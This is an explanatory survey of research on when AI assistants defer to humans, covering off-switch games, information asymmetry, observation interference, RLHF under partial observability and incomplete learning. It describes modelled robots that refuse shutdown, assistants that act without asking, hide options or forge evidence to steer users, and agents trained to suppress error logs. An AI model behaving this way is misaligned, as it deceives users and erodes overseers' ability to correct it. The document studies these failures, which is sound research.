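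The test can't detect every error. Carey describes a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. Whichever one the human orders, the robot sees her order the same action, so it predicts her perfectly and passes. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never obey an order to shut down.

### Repeated tasks and costly questions

The off-switch game also ends after one decision. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave extend it to 100 rounds and two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut down. In the original game the robot would comply, because it has learned that the action is bad and has no other action to propose. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on and propose the second action. They fix this by also letting the human answer "wait", so that an order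 to shut down means no available action is worth taking.

People also make more errors when judging longer plans. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, which people can judge more reliably, but then it would have to ask constantly, like a household robot that needs permission to pick up each mug. In the hotel example with a 10% error rate, asking is worth 5.4 more than booking at once, so the robot asks only if interrupting Alice makes her worse off by less than that. With the more confident robot and a perfectly rational Alice, the limit is 0.5.

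A reader of the post doubts that small steps are safe either, since nobody can tell what a program is doing from the individual bits sent over an internet connection. The reader is also less concerned about human irrationality than about wrong models of it. A robot can allow for a person's errors if it knows exactly how the person errs, but it may never recover if its model of those errors is wrong. Freedman agrees that wrong models are a severe problem.

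When Freedman and Gleave's robot refuses to shut down after the human rejects its proposal, it usually waits or asks about something else, and is unlikely to carry out the rejected plan. They find this somewhat reassuring and suggest treating correctability as a matter of degree. That is reasonable for a robot whose model is roughly right, but Carey's faulty robot carries out the action that the human tried to stop.

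### Agents that would rather not ask

Neth questions the off-switch result even for agents with a sound model. One of his two objections is that an agent may not value learning. The off-switch result resembles Good's theorem on free information, which assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update correctly. Under some other theories of rational choice, an agent gives extra weight to the worst outcomes and may therefore avoid evidence that could mislead it. Many people are cautious in this way, and Neth thinks they may want machines that share their caution, although one could decide not to build such agents.

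An agent also has reason to doubt its own updating, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical machine can malfunction. Neth argues that if the agent gives any probability to updating wrongly, maximizing expected utility requires it to refuse free information in some situations. The argument establishes that such situations exist, but not that an agent would meet them often.

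The other objection is that the agent may not learn what people actually prefer. A noisy line may turn "yes" into "no", and people sometimes lie about what they want or deceive themselves. Neth returns to the confident hotel robot, for which G is 40.5 and L is 0.5. If Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Booking at once is worth 40, which is more than waiting if ε is above about 1.2%. At any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot will not defer.

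This robot satisfies the assumptions of Good's theorem, so it would still accept Alice's answer as free information. But at an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel whatever she said. Learning her answer and then choosing is worth 40, while waiting and doing as she says is worth 39.68. In the original game, where her answers are always right, listening to her and deferring to her lead to the same choice. Neth writes that it "seems like cold comfort" that the robot here would still listen to her when it would not defer.

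The robot may be right to overrule Alice. If its prior is reasonable, her refusal is more likely to be a mistake than in the earlier example, and booking anyway serves her better on average. But the off-switch game was meant to make a machine safe without a correct statement of what people want. If deference depends on the prior, the designer has to get the prior right instead, which may be just as hard. In Neth's example, a machine is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, so it carries out the plan without asking.

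### Who can tell that the agent knows enough

Both sides accept that a learning agent will eventually trust itself over the people it serves. Russell's side expects this to be harmless, because an agent with a broad prior will by then understand people well. Yudkowsky's side expects the agent to stop learning while its goal is still wrong, and to resist anyone who tries to fix it. The agent's confidence isn't evidence for either view, since Carey's faulty robot is as sure of itself as the working one.

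Someone else therefore has to check. One proposal is to let the agent learn as much as possible before deployment, then inspect its learned preferences. Another, which *The Veto Variable* attributes to Christiano, is to reward deference in training and penalize attempts to avoid shutdown, in the hope that deference becomes a stable trait. That might make deference depend less on the agent's uncertainty, but a designer would still need evidence that the agent had acquired the trait.

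A person could also compare the agent's choices with her own. Suppose Alice errs on 10% of trips, and the hotel robot records what it would do on each trip before she decides. If the robot is always right, they will disagree on 10% of trips. If it is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent of hers, they will disagree on 34%. Someone who knows how often Alice errs could therefore detect the problem without knowing who was right on any trip. But the comparison works only while the robot reports its choice and waits for hers. A robot that believes its own evidence is conclusive expects to lose 2.6 per trip by waiting.

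## Does better information make an assistant defer more?

The hotel robot stopped deferring to Alice after it read her old reviews, because her answer could no longer give it new information. But an assistant does not always defer more when the human knows more relative to it. That relationship holds when one side knows everything the other knows. Garber and colleagues found that it can fail when each side knows something the other doesn't, even if the human never errs and the assistant has exactly the same goal as she does. So a designer can't always protect deference by giving the human more information or the assistant less.

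### The File Deletion Game

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters. Garber and colleagues study a version in which the human and the assistant may each see only part of the state of the world. An observation structure specifies what each side might observe and the probability of each pair of observations in each state. After observing, the assistant can act, shut down, or wait for the human's decision, as in the original game. Both sides get the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead. Garber and colleagues ask when the assistant waits under an optimal policy pair, which is a pair of policies, one for each side, with the highest expected payoff.

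In the main example, a woman asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Modern code crashes a computer that runs version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 just fails to delete the files. Doing nothing is worth 0.

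| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. If the woman has version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. If she has version 2.0, running it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code at once and asks first only about modern code. Legacy code then runs on both versions and modern code runs only on version 2.0. This policy pair is optimal, with an expected payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. If the assistant had asked about legacy code, the woman with version 1.0 would have refused it because it might have been modern. The assistant therefore bypasses a rational person who shares its goal, even though she knows which version she has and it doesn't.

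### When one side knows everything the other knows

An assistant's observations are redundant if they reveal nothing about the state beyond what the human has observed. In symbols, P(*o*_A | *o*_H, *s*) = P(*o*_A | *o*_H) for every state *s*, where *o*_A is the assistant's observation and *o*_H is the human's. Garber and colleagues prove that under some optimal policy pair, the assistant can always wait if its own observations are redundant, and need never wait if the human's are. The side with redundant observations loses nothing by letting the other decide, even if neither knows the full state.

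Extra information also can't lower the payoff under an optimal policy pair. To compare observation structures, Garber and colleagues use garblings. A garbling is a rule that replaces each pair of observations with another pair, possibly at random. One structure is more informative than another if garbling it produces the other, provided that the garbling scrambles each side's observation separately. (The two scramblings may depend on a shared coin toss.)

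Without this condition, a garbling could pass information between the two sides. Suppose two fair coins are flipped and each side sees a different one. Acting is worth 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. The best achievable expected payoff is 3/4. With a garbling in which the human learns whether the coins differ and the assistant learns nothing, it rises to 1.

### Telling the human more

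These results don't settle whether the assistant waits more often as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues answer this question with a second file-deletion example, in which the woman has one of three versions and the assistant has code of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| Operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
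| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first the woman sees only the first digit of her version number. If it is 2, she approves. If it is 1, running the code is worth −3/4 on average, so she stops it. The assistant does best by waiting with both types of code, which gives an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now suppose she sees the full version number. On version 1.1, running the code is worth 1/2 on average, so she approves there too, which is right for type B code but wrong for type A. With type A code, waiting now yields a total of −2 + 3 = 1 across the three versions, while running it at once yields 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. The assistant therefore runs type A code without asking and waits only with type B. The expected payoff rises to (2 + 6)/6 = 4/3, but the assistant waits only half the time.

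Her extra information would have raised the payoff from 1 to 7/6 even if the assistant had kept waiting every time. The assistant gains another 1/6 by not asking.

### Telling the assistant less

Giving the assistant less information can fail in the same way. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that can try to fix all the bugs in a program, at the risk of adding new ones. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant sees how many bugs there are.

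| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

If the assistant can tell all three levels apart, it waits when there are few or some bugs, and the programmer approves only if she is a novice. When there are many bugs, it acts at once. The expected payoff is (2 + 3 + 4 + 2)/6 = 11/6. If it can't tell "some" from "many", acting in those two cases gives a total payoff of 8 and waiting gives 7, so it waits only when there are few bugs. It then waits in a third of cases instead of two thirds, and the expected payoff falls to 5/3.

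### Adding messages

If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always wait without loss, because the human then has all of its information. But a limited message can make the assistant wait less often than it would with no communication. The table below adapts an example by Garber and colleagues. The assistant sees the column, the human sees the row, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

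| Human sees | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With no messages, the assistant does best to wait every time. The human approves only in row 4, for an expected payoff of 30/12 = 2.5. If the assistant can send one of two messages, it tells the human whether the column is A or B and waits in both cases, but acts without asking in column C. The payoff rises to 39/12 = 3.25. If it also waited in column C, it would have to reuse one of the messages, and the payoff would be at most 38/12. (The two plans tie in the original example, so this table changes three payoffs to separate them.) With a third message, the assistant can wait every time again, which raises the payoff to 43/12.

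The assistant can go from always waiting to almost never waiting when it gains one message, if Garber and colleagues make columns A and B rarer and adjust the payoffs. Restricting the human's messages can also backfire. In another of their examples, taking away her choice between two messages makes the assistant wait in 20% of cases instead of 40%, and lowers the payoff from 1.3 to 1.

### Why the rule fails

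The two policies together determine the states in which the action goes ahead, and what each side can observe limits which sets of states are possible. In the example with three versions, under the optimal pair of policies, the action goes ahead in every state except the one worth −5. No pair could achieve this while the woman saw only the first digit. New information adds possible sets and removes none, so the payoff can't fall. But achieving the best of the new sets may require more or less waiting.

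By waiting, the assistant can also signal what it knows. In the File Deletion Game, a woman who knows the assistant's policy can infer from its question that the code is modern. If it asked every time, she would learn nothing from the question, so the assistant has a reason to ask selectively. New information or messages can change which cases are most useful to ask about. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise recasts the original problem as a signalling game, in which one player's move can reveal private information to another.

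But signalling isn't the whole explanation. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who decides only from what she has seen herself and ignores what the assistant's question reveals. This may be more realistic, since finding an optimal policy pair is NP-hard, and experiments suggest that people who can't coordinate in advance reason only a step or two about each other. She makes the same decisions as before in both file-deletion examples and the bug-fixing example, so the assistant behaves the same way too.

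### When more information makes the result worse

If the human ignores the signal, better information can even lower the payoff. In the next example, the human learns something about the row, the assistant sees the column, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| Row | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose she can tell only whether the row is 3. If it isn't 3, acting is worth 1/4 on average, so she approves. The assistant waits in column A and shuts itself down in column B, which gives an expected payoff of (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

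If the human sees the exact row, she stops the action in row 2, where it is worth −1/2 on average. She approves only in row 1, so the assistant waits in both columns, and the payoff falls to (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3. A human who knew that the assistant asks only in column A would approve in row 2 and keep the payoff at 1/2.

Here better information makes the assistant defer more often, and the human ends up worse off. An assistant that could choose what the human sees would show her only whether the row is 3.

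### Choosing what the human sees

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that can make this choice. The assistant shares the human's goal but has to learn what it is. An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and on the immediate payoff but given the human strictly more information.

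For example, a user asks her computer to list the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors. Only some versions are compatible with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. It can't send her a message, but it can hide versions from the list. Installing a compatible version is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. If one of four listed versions is compatible, she will pick it a quarter of the time, but if the assistant hides the other three, she will always pick it. The assistant interferes in every optimal policy pair for this game.

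Whether the shorter list is less informative depends on what the user knows about the assistant. If she knows that it hides exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the shorter list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that if we judge interference by the assistant's whole policy in this way, there is always an optimal policy pair that avoids it. They also show that a human who knows the assistant's policy can keep accurate probabilities even when the assistant interferes. A user who doesn't know the policy may conclude that the hidden versions don't exist.

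The assistant doesn't need to interfere if it has no private information, or if it can tell the human everything it knows at no cost. But these results assume the human responds optimally. If she makes mistakes, hiding information can help even when the assistant knows nothing she doesn't. Suppose she chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. She picks the better one with probability e^*d*/(1 + e^*d*), where *d* is the difference in value as she understands it. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary shows only which setting is better.

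- With the summary, she sees an average difference of 4 and picks correctly 98.2% of the time, for an expected value of 3.93.
- With the manual, she picks correctly 73.1% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, for an expected value of 3.86.

So the assistant shows her the summary. The advantage is small and depends on this model of human error, which Emmons and colleagues did not test on people.

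An assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. In another example, a user chooses between two computers that differ only in the make of their processor. Later, the assistant will have to choose for her between a graphics computer and an ordinary one, without knowing which she prefers. It can make one of the present computers look like a graphics computer and watch what she picks. If all her preferences are equally likely, an honest display gives her a payoff of 1 now and an average of 5 later, when the assistant has to guess. The false display gives her an average of 0.5 now and 10 later, so an assistant that shares her goal will choose it. This assistant forges evidence, whereas the one that hid versions from a list only selected it. If the user and the assistant could exchange messages freely, it could ask her instead.

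Emmons and colleagues also simulated a human choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1. The human saw one number for every product. The assistant saw the other number for some of them and could hide products from her. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products always lowered the payoff. The more it knew, the more it gained by hiding some. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best to show her only one product.

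That result weakens any guarantee that only requires the assistant to wait. An assistant that always waits for approval can still decide the outcome if it controls what the human sees, even though she formally makes every choice.

### Training on feedback from people who see only part

The assistants discussed so far aim to maximize the human's real payoff. Many language models instead learn from people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare records of a system's behaviour, developers fit a reward function to those comparisons, and the system learns to maximize that function. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong when the people making the comparisons see only part of what happened.

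In their example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and the evaluator would subtract another 1 for a hidden failure, bringing the total to −5. She sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. If she considers these equally likely, she values such a log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. If the installation succeeds half the time, the agent's options compare as follows.

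| After installing the drivers, the agent | Real average value | Average value as the evaluator judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training favours the agent that hides errors, although the evaluator would prefer the one that shows them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where an agent scores better by making people overestimate its results. Hiding errors raises the agent's score whenever the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure is below 5/6.

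Making her more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and she assigns a probability of 0.9 to a hidden failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but she would judge the resulting log to be worth −4.4. Trying openly is worth −2.5 both in reality and in her judgment, so training favours that. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to avoid being underrated. They prove that if the state fully determines what the evaluator observes, a policy that is best by her feedback but not in reality must show at least one of these faults, compared with a truly best policy that her feedback doesn't rank first.

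The assistant goes wrong because it optimizes for the user's judgement instead of the result. Emmons and colleagues give a similar example in which the assistant's goal is the payoff it shares with the user. An installation succeeds half the time, and the user must then decide whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Her best choice without a log is not to run it, for a payoff of 0, whereas a log lets her run it only after a success, for an average payoff of 0.5. The assistant therefore turns logging on, which reveals its failures.

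A designer could instead correct the feedback to account for what the evaluator could see. In four small tests by Lang and colleagues, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training with this correction found it three times. In the remaining test, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's feedback can't distinguish the two cases. However much feedback she gives, it will fit reward functions that assign an enormous value to success with errors suppressed. The correction also requires a model of what she believes after seeing each log. Lang and colleagues show that small errors in this model do little harm, but only if her feedback leaves no such ambiguity.

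### Is less deference a problem if the payoff rises?

One objection to the results of Garber and colleagues is that an optimal policy pair is by definition the best one for the human, so nothing seems wrong if the assistant waits less often and she does better. They reply that the payoff may be only the closest available approximation to what she acts to achieve. Most ways of writing down a payoff can't express every preference a person might have. Acting without approval could then raise the payoff while making her worse off overall.

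In the first File Deletion Game, the assistant gains 0.75 on average by acting alone in half of all cases, or 1.5 each time. If the payoffs omit a loss of more than 1.5 each time the assistant acts alone, the woman would be better off with an assistant that always waits. In the example with three versions, an omitted loss of more than 1/3 would be enough. A designer can't measure a loss that nobody has thought of, but can work out how much constant deference would give up under the stated payoffs. If that is as little as 1/6 of a point, it may be worth giving up to protect against an incomplete payoff.

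These results prove that such cases exist, but Garber and colleagues don't know how often they arise in practice. Their game also lasts only one round and has no penalty for asking. Later models relax some of these limits. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models when to use human oversight if it is a limited resource, but doesn't include uncertainty about what the human wants. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds private information about the human's preferences, which only she knows, and about how good the AI's proposals are likely to be, which only the AI knows. The AI chooses whether to defer, and the human chooses whether to override it.

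The most dependable remedy in the one-round game is for the assistant to tell the human everything it knows. In the first File Deletion Game, it would tell her which type of code it has. She would then approve only the matching combinations, the assistant would always wait, and the payoff would rise from 7/4 to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Emmons and colleagues note that real messages take time to read and that people sometimes misunderstand them. For legacy code, explaining and then asking yields 1.5 on average, compared with 1 for running it immediately. The assistant would go back to acting alone if reading the explanation reduced the payoff by more than 0.5.

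## What if the truth is missing or never tested?

An assistant that tells a person everything it knows can still be wrong, because its choices limit what it learns. Sometimes the truth is in the hypothesis space, but the agent never does anything that would reveal it. In other cases the designer left the truth out, and the agent settles on whichever false hypothesis best fits the data it chose to collect. Either can happen even if the agent applies Bayes' rule correctly.

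### A seller who never learns

Suppose a seller sets a price *p* each week without knowing how price affects sales. She gives probability 3/4 to average sales of 10 − *p* and probability 1/4 to average sales of 18 − 3*p*. Actual sales vary randomly around the average, in the same way under both hypotheses. She therefore expects to sell 12 − 1.5*p*, and her expected revenue, *p*(12 − 1.5*p*), is highest at a price of 4.

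| Price | Average sales if demand is 10 − *p* | Average sales if demand is 18 − 3*p* | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 22.5 |

At a price of 4, average sales are 6 under both hypotheses, and any sales figure is equally likely under each. Her probabilities therefore stay at 3/4 and 1/4, and she charges 4 again the next week. If she knew the demand curve, she would either charge 5 and earn 25 or charge 3 and earn 27, depending on the curve, for an average of 25.5 a week. Because she never learns the curve, she earns an average of 24, which is 1.5 less. Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because learning isn't free.

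Economists call this incomplete learning. It can happen even if the seller doesn't start with exactly these probabilities. In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) study a seller who makes an offer to one customer at a time. The chance of a sale at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*, and both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1. A seller who maximizes immediate revenue charges 1 when she believes the second formula has a 2/3 probability of being correct. The closer her belief is to 2/3, the closer her price is to 1, and the less she learns from each customer's response. Harrison and colleagues prove that her belief can approach 2/3 but never cross it.

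Conservation of expected evidence then determines how often she gets stuck. If she starts at 1/2, her probability for the second curve ends at either 0 or 2/3. Its average must still be 1/2, so it ends at 2/3 three times in four. It always ends there when the second curve is true, and half the time when the first one is.

Two simple remedies are for the seller to keep her price at least a fixed distance from 1, or to charge a test price whenever her belief comes close to 2/3. In simulations with 2,000 customers, the best version of the test-price rule lost only as much revenue as a fully informed seller would expect to earn from about four customers. With the same settings but a "test" price of 1, the loss was equal to the expected revenue from about 144 customers. Harrison and colleagues also give an example with curved demand in which the seller needs no remedy. As her belief changes, her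 best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12, skipping the uninformative price of 0.95, so she always learns the truth.

### How much patience it takes

A seller who cares about later revenue may give up some revenue now to learn the demand curve. In the first example, each week at a price of 5 loses 1.5 on average, and knowing the demand curve gains 1.5 a week afterwards. Suppose the seller needs *k* weeks at that price to learn the curve, and revenue a week from now is worth δ times as much as revenue today. The discounted loss during the test is 1.5(1 − δ*ᵏ*)/(1 − δ), and the discounted gain afterwards is 1.5δ*ᵏ*/(1 − δ), so testing is better than charging 4 forever if δ*ᵏ* is above 1/2. If the test takes ten weeks, δ has to be above about 0.933.

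A smaller price change doesn't reduce the total cost of learning. At a price of 4 + *d*, the seller loses 1.5*d*² a week, and average sales under the two hypotheses differ by 2*d*. The information from a week's sales is proportional to the square of that difference, so it also shrinks in proportion to *d*². At a price of 4.01, she loses almost nothing each week, but she needs about 10,000 times as many weeks to learn the same amount as at a price of 5.

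Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that even a seller who plans ahead optimally may never learn the truth if she has only a finite set of prices. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, found the same for a continuous range of prices and two possible linear demand curves. Loertscher and McLennan (2012), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, extended this to more than two hypotheses and gave conditions under which an agent that puts a small positive weight on the future can still fail to ever learn the truth.

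In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) show that an agent's beliefs settle under broad conditions, but not always on the truth. Complete learning is optimal in only some of their cases. In *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991) report that whether the agent eventually reaches the highest possible payoff depends heavily on local features of the payoff function, such as its smoothness.

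The seller can escape if she is patient enough, because there are only two demand curves and the gain from telling them apart doesn't shrink. An agent that considers a continuous range of possibilities faces a harder problem. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) study an agent that chooses an action *x* and sees an outcome that averages α + β*x*, with both α and β unknown. They prove that for every δ below 1, and for almost all true values that meet some mild conditions, an optimal agent's estimate of β settles on a wrong value with probability 1. As the agent's beliefs become more precise, it gains less from further experiments, and eventually it varies *x* too little to pin down β. The agent can foresee all this, and following the policy is still best by its own standards.

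In one of their examples, a firm chooses the size *x* of an advertising campaign and receives the outcome, which averages α + β*x*, minus *x*²/2. If α and β are both 1, the best campaign has size 1. If the firm instead believes that α is 1.25 and β is 0.5, it chooses a campaign of size 0.5 and expects an outcome of 1.5. That is the true average at that size, so the results give the firm no reason to change its beliefs.

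The size of the error depends on the prior. In simulations with δ = 0.6, firms that began with a fairly confident estimate of 0.5 for β had a median estimate of 0.53 after 1,000 periods. For each δ below 1, Kaji and colleagues can find priors concentrated enough to preserve a large error, but the theorem does not imply that a patient agent will be badly wrong.

An infinitely patient agent, which cares only about its long-run average payoff, can learn the truth without lowering that average. It can experiment less and less often, so that the average payoff lost to experiments falls to zero. Outside data, or conditions that vary independently of the agent's actions, can also reveal a truth that the agent's own choices would never test.

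Automated systems often don't plan ahead. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) covers agents that follow any smooth rule, including software that maximizes its payoff one period at a time. Such an agent fails to learn the truth if it changes its action in response to changes in its beliefs that don't affect the outcome it predicts for its current action. An agent that always aims for the same predicted outcome, as a thermostat does, doesn't respond to such changes and may well learn the truth. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, find a similar failure in a controller that treats its latest estimate as exact. With positive probability, its estimates settle on a value that may be wrong and that its own actions can't correct.

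### Dogmatic priors

The seller keeps charging 4 because a test would lose her a little revenue. An agent can also avoid a test because it believes the result would be disastrous. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this can happen even to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some prior probability to every environment a computer could simulate. If AIXI's real environment is computable, its hypothesis space therefore includes the truth.

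Leike and Hutter assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any policy π that a computer could carry out, they construct an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, its reward is 0 from then on. They define a prior that gives this environment a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/(1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number. They call this a dogmatic prior.

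While the agent follows π, both parts of the prior assign the same probabilities to its observations, so their weights never change. The agent expects a reward of at most ε/(1 + ε) from deviating, because it expects deviation to earn anything only if the ordinary mixture is right. It therefore follows π as long as it expects an average reward above ε from doing so. If ε is 0.05, it will stay with a policy that it expects to earn 0.06, even if another policy would actually earn 1.

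The same problem occurs in much simpler settings. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a dogmatic prior can make the agent keep pulling any one slot-machine lever that it expects to pay something, or keep going round any loop with a positive expected reward.

A designer could use such a prior on purpose. Suppose the household robot gives a probability of 0.95 to the hypothesis that acting without permission will bring lasting ruin, and this hypothesis otherwise makes the same predictions as the alternatives. Nothing the robot learns while it keeps asking can change the 0.95, so reading the shopping list no longer ends its deference. This is one of the few deference priors that survive the agent's own inquiries. But it works because the robot never tests the belief, which may be false. The belief must also concern only this robot's actions. If it covered all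 robots, seeing another one clean a kitchen unasked without harm would refute it.

Leike and Hutter note that adding a separate drive to explore can reduce the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. The seller would then charge 5 in three-quarters of the weeks and 3 in the rest. She would never charge 4, so she would learn from every week's sales. But an agent that tests its fears will also test the correct ones, and if deviating really does bring permanent ruin, a single test will cause it.

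### A constraint that always holds and is false

The seller and AIXI both had the truth in their hypothesis spaces. Now suppose the household robot can use any fraction *x* of a tank of water on the garden. The true value is 4*x*(1 − *x*), so half a tank is worth 1, while a full tank drowns the plants and is worth 0. The designer believes more water is never worse, so the robot's hypothesis space contains only straight lines through zero, θ*x* with θ ≥ 0.

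The robot tries different amounts and sees the true value plus normally distributed noise. With enough data, its posterior concentrates on the slope with the smallest average squared error. That slope is the sum of *x* times the true value, divided by the sum of *x*², with both sums taken over all its queries. If the robot splits its queries evenly between 0.25 and 1, the slope is (0.25 × 0.75 + 1 × 0)/(0.0625 + 1), or about 0.18.

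| Where the robot queries | Slope it learns | Predicted value at 0.25 | Predicted value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Only at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half at each | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| True value | | 0.75 | 0 |

The robot can move its estimate anywhere from 0 to 3 by choosing where to query, even though all its data are genuine. It will also become confident in the result. After 1,000 evenly split queries with a noise standard deviation of 1, its posterior has a standard deviation of only about 0.04, although a slope of 0.18 is far from the truth at a quarter of a tank.

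Monotonicity is false above half a tank, but it holds in every one of these posteriors because mixtures preserve it. The robot therefore always expects a full tank to be best, and no evidence can lead it to use less.

A more flexible model doesn't help if the designer keeps the constraint. Suppose the robot can learn any curve that never falls. If it splits its queries evenly between 0.25 and 1, the best-fitting curve has a value of 0.375 at both points, the average of the true values, 0.75 and 0. If the designer drops the constraint and allows curves of the form *ax* − *bx*², the same data gives *a* = *b* = 4, which is the true curve. The result is the same however the robot divides its queries between the two points.

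### Where the robot's behaviour settles

So far the robot's queries and its use of the water have been separate. If it learns only from the amounts it actually uses, its beliefs and its data affect each other. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes where such a process can settle. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent's actions are optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs fit the resulting data as well as anything in its hypothesis space can. Fit is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and actual distributions are the same. With normal noise of a fixed size, the best fit also has the smallest squared error.

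Every equilibrium for the watering robot is as bad as possible. If the robot sometimes used part of a tank, it would see a positive value and learn a positive slope, which would make a full tank the best choice. It can therefore settle only on a full tank or no water, both of which are worth 0, and the slope it learns is zero. Its predictions are then perfectly accurate for what it does, so a designer who checks them will find nothing wrong.

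An agent can also start with correct beliefs about what it is learning and end up with wrong ones as it learns. Kaji and colleagues describe 2018 work by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack on a person who is certain that his ability is higher than it is. When results fall short, he blames outside circumstances. He may then change his behaviour to suit this mistaken view, which can make his results worse and lead him to blame circumstances even more.

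In the advertising example, let α and β both be 1 again, but suppose the firm is certain that α is 1.24. It starts with the correct β, runs a campaign of size 1 and expects an average outcome of 2.24. The true average is 2, so the firm lowers its estimate of β to 0.76 and cuts the campaign to that size. The average outcome is now 1.76, which is again lower than the firm expected, and the estimate drops to 0.68. If the firm keeps refitting β to its latest average, the estimate approaches 0.6. The firm's true payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.42, so it would have earned more by keeping its initial estimate.

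In this example, the error comes from a belief that the firm can't revise. Kaji and colleagues show that an agent that can revise both numbers can still get stuck near the same wrong belief if its prior is concentrated enough and close enough to that belief. A designer who finds an agent in this state can't tell from its predictions alone whether the truth is missing from its hypothesis space or only untested.

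### What reweighting restores

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, a system chooses which examples to have labelled. Researchers have long known that this choice causes sampling bias, meaning that the chosen examples no longer represent the cases the system will face. This bias matters most when no hypothesis fits all the data. If the robot's hypothesis space contained the true curve, its reasons for choosing a query would cancel out of Bayes' rule, and any sufficiently varied set of queries would lead it to that curve.

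Suppose the owner asks for a quarter of a tank on 90% of days and a full tank on the other 10%, and the robot only has to predict the value. The best line for those days has a slope of (0.9 × 0.1875)/(0.9 × 0.0625 + 0.1), or 1.08. But if the robot divides its queries evenly, it learns a slope of 0.18, and its average squared error over the owner's days is about 0.45, compared with 0.32 for the best line.

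*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) corrects for this selection bias by weighting examples. Examples arrive one at a time, and the system requests each label with some probability *q*. If it requests the label, it gives the example a weight of 1/*q*. On average, each example then contributes *q* × 1/*q* = 1 times its error, as it would if the system had requested every label. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that the correction is exact because the system sets the probabilities itself, so the selection bias is known.

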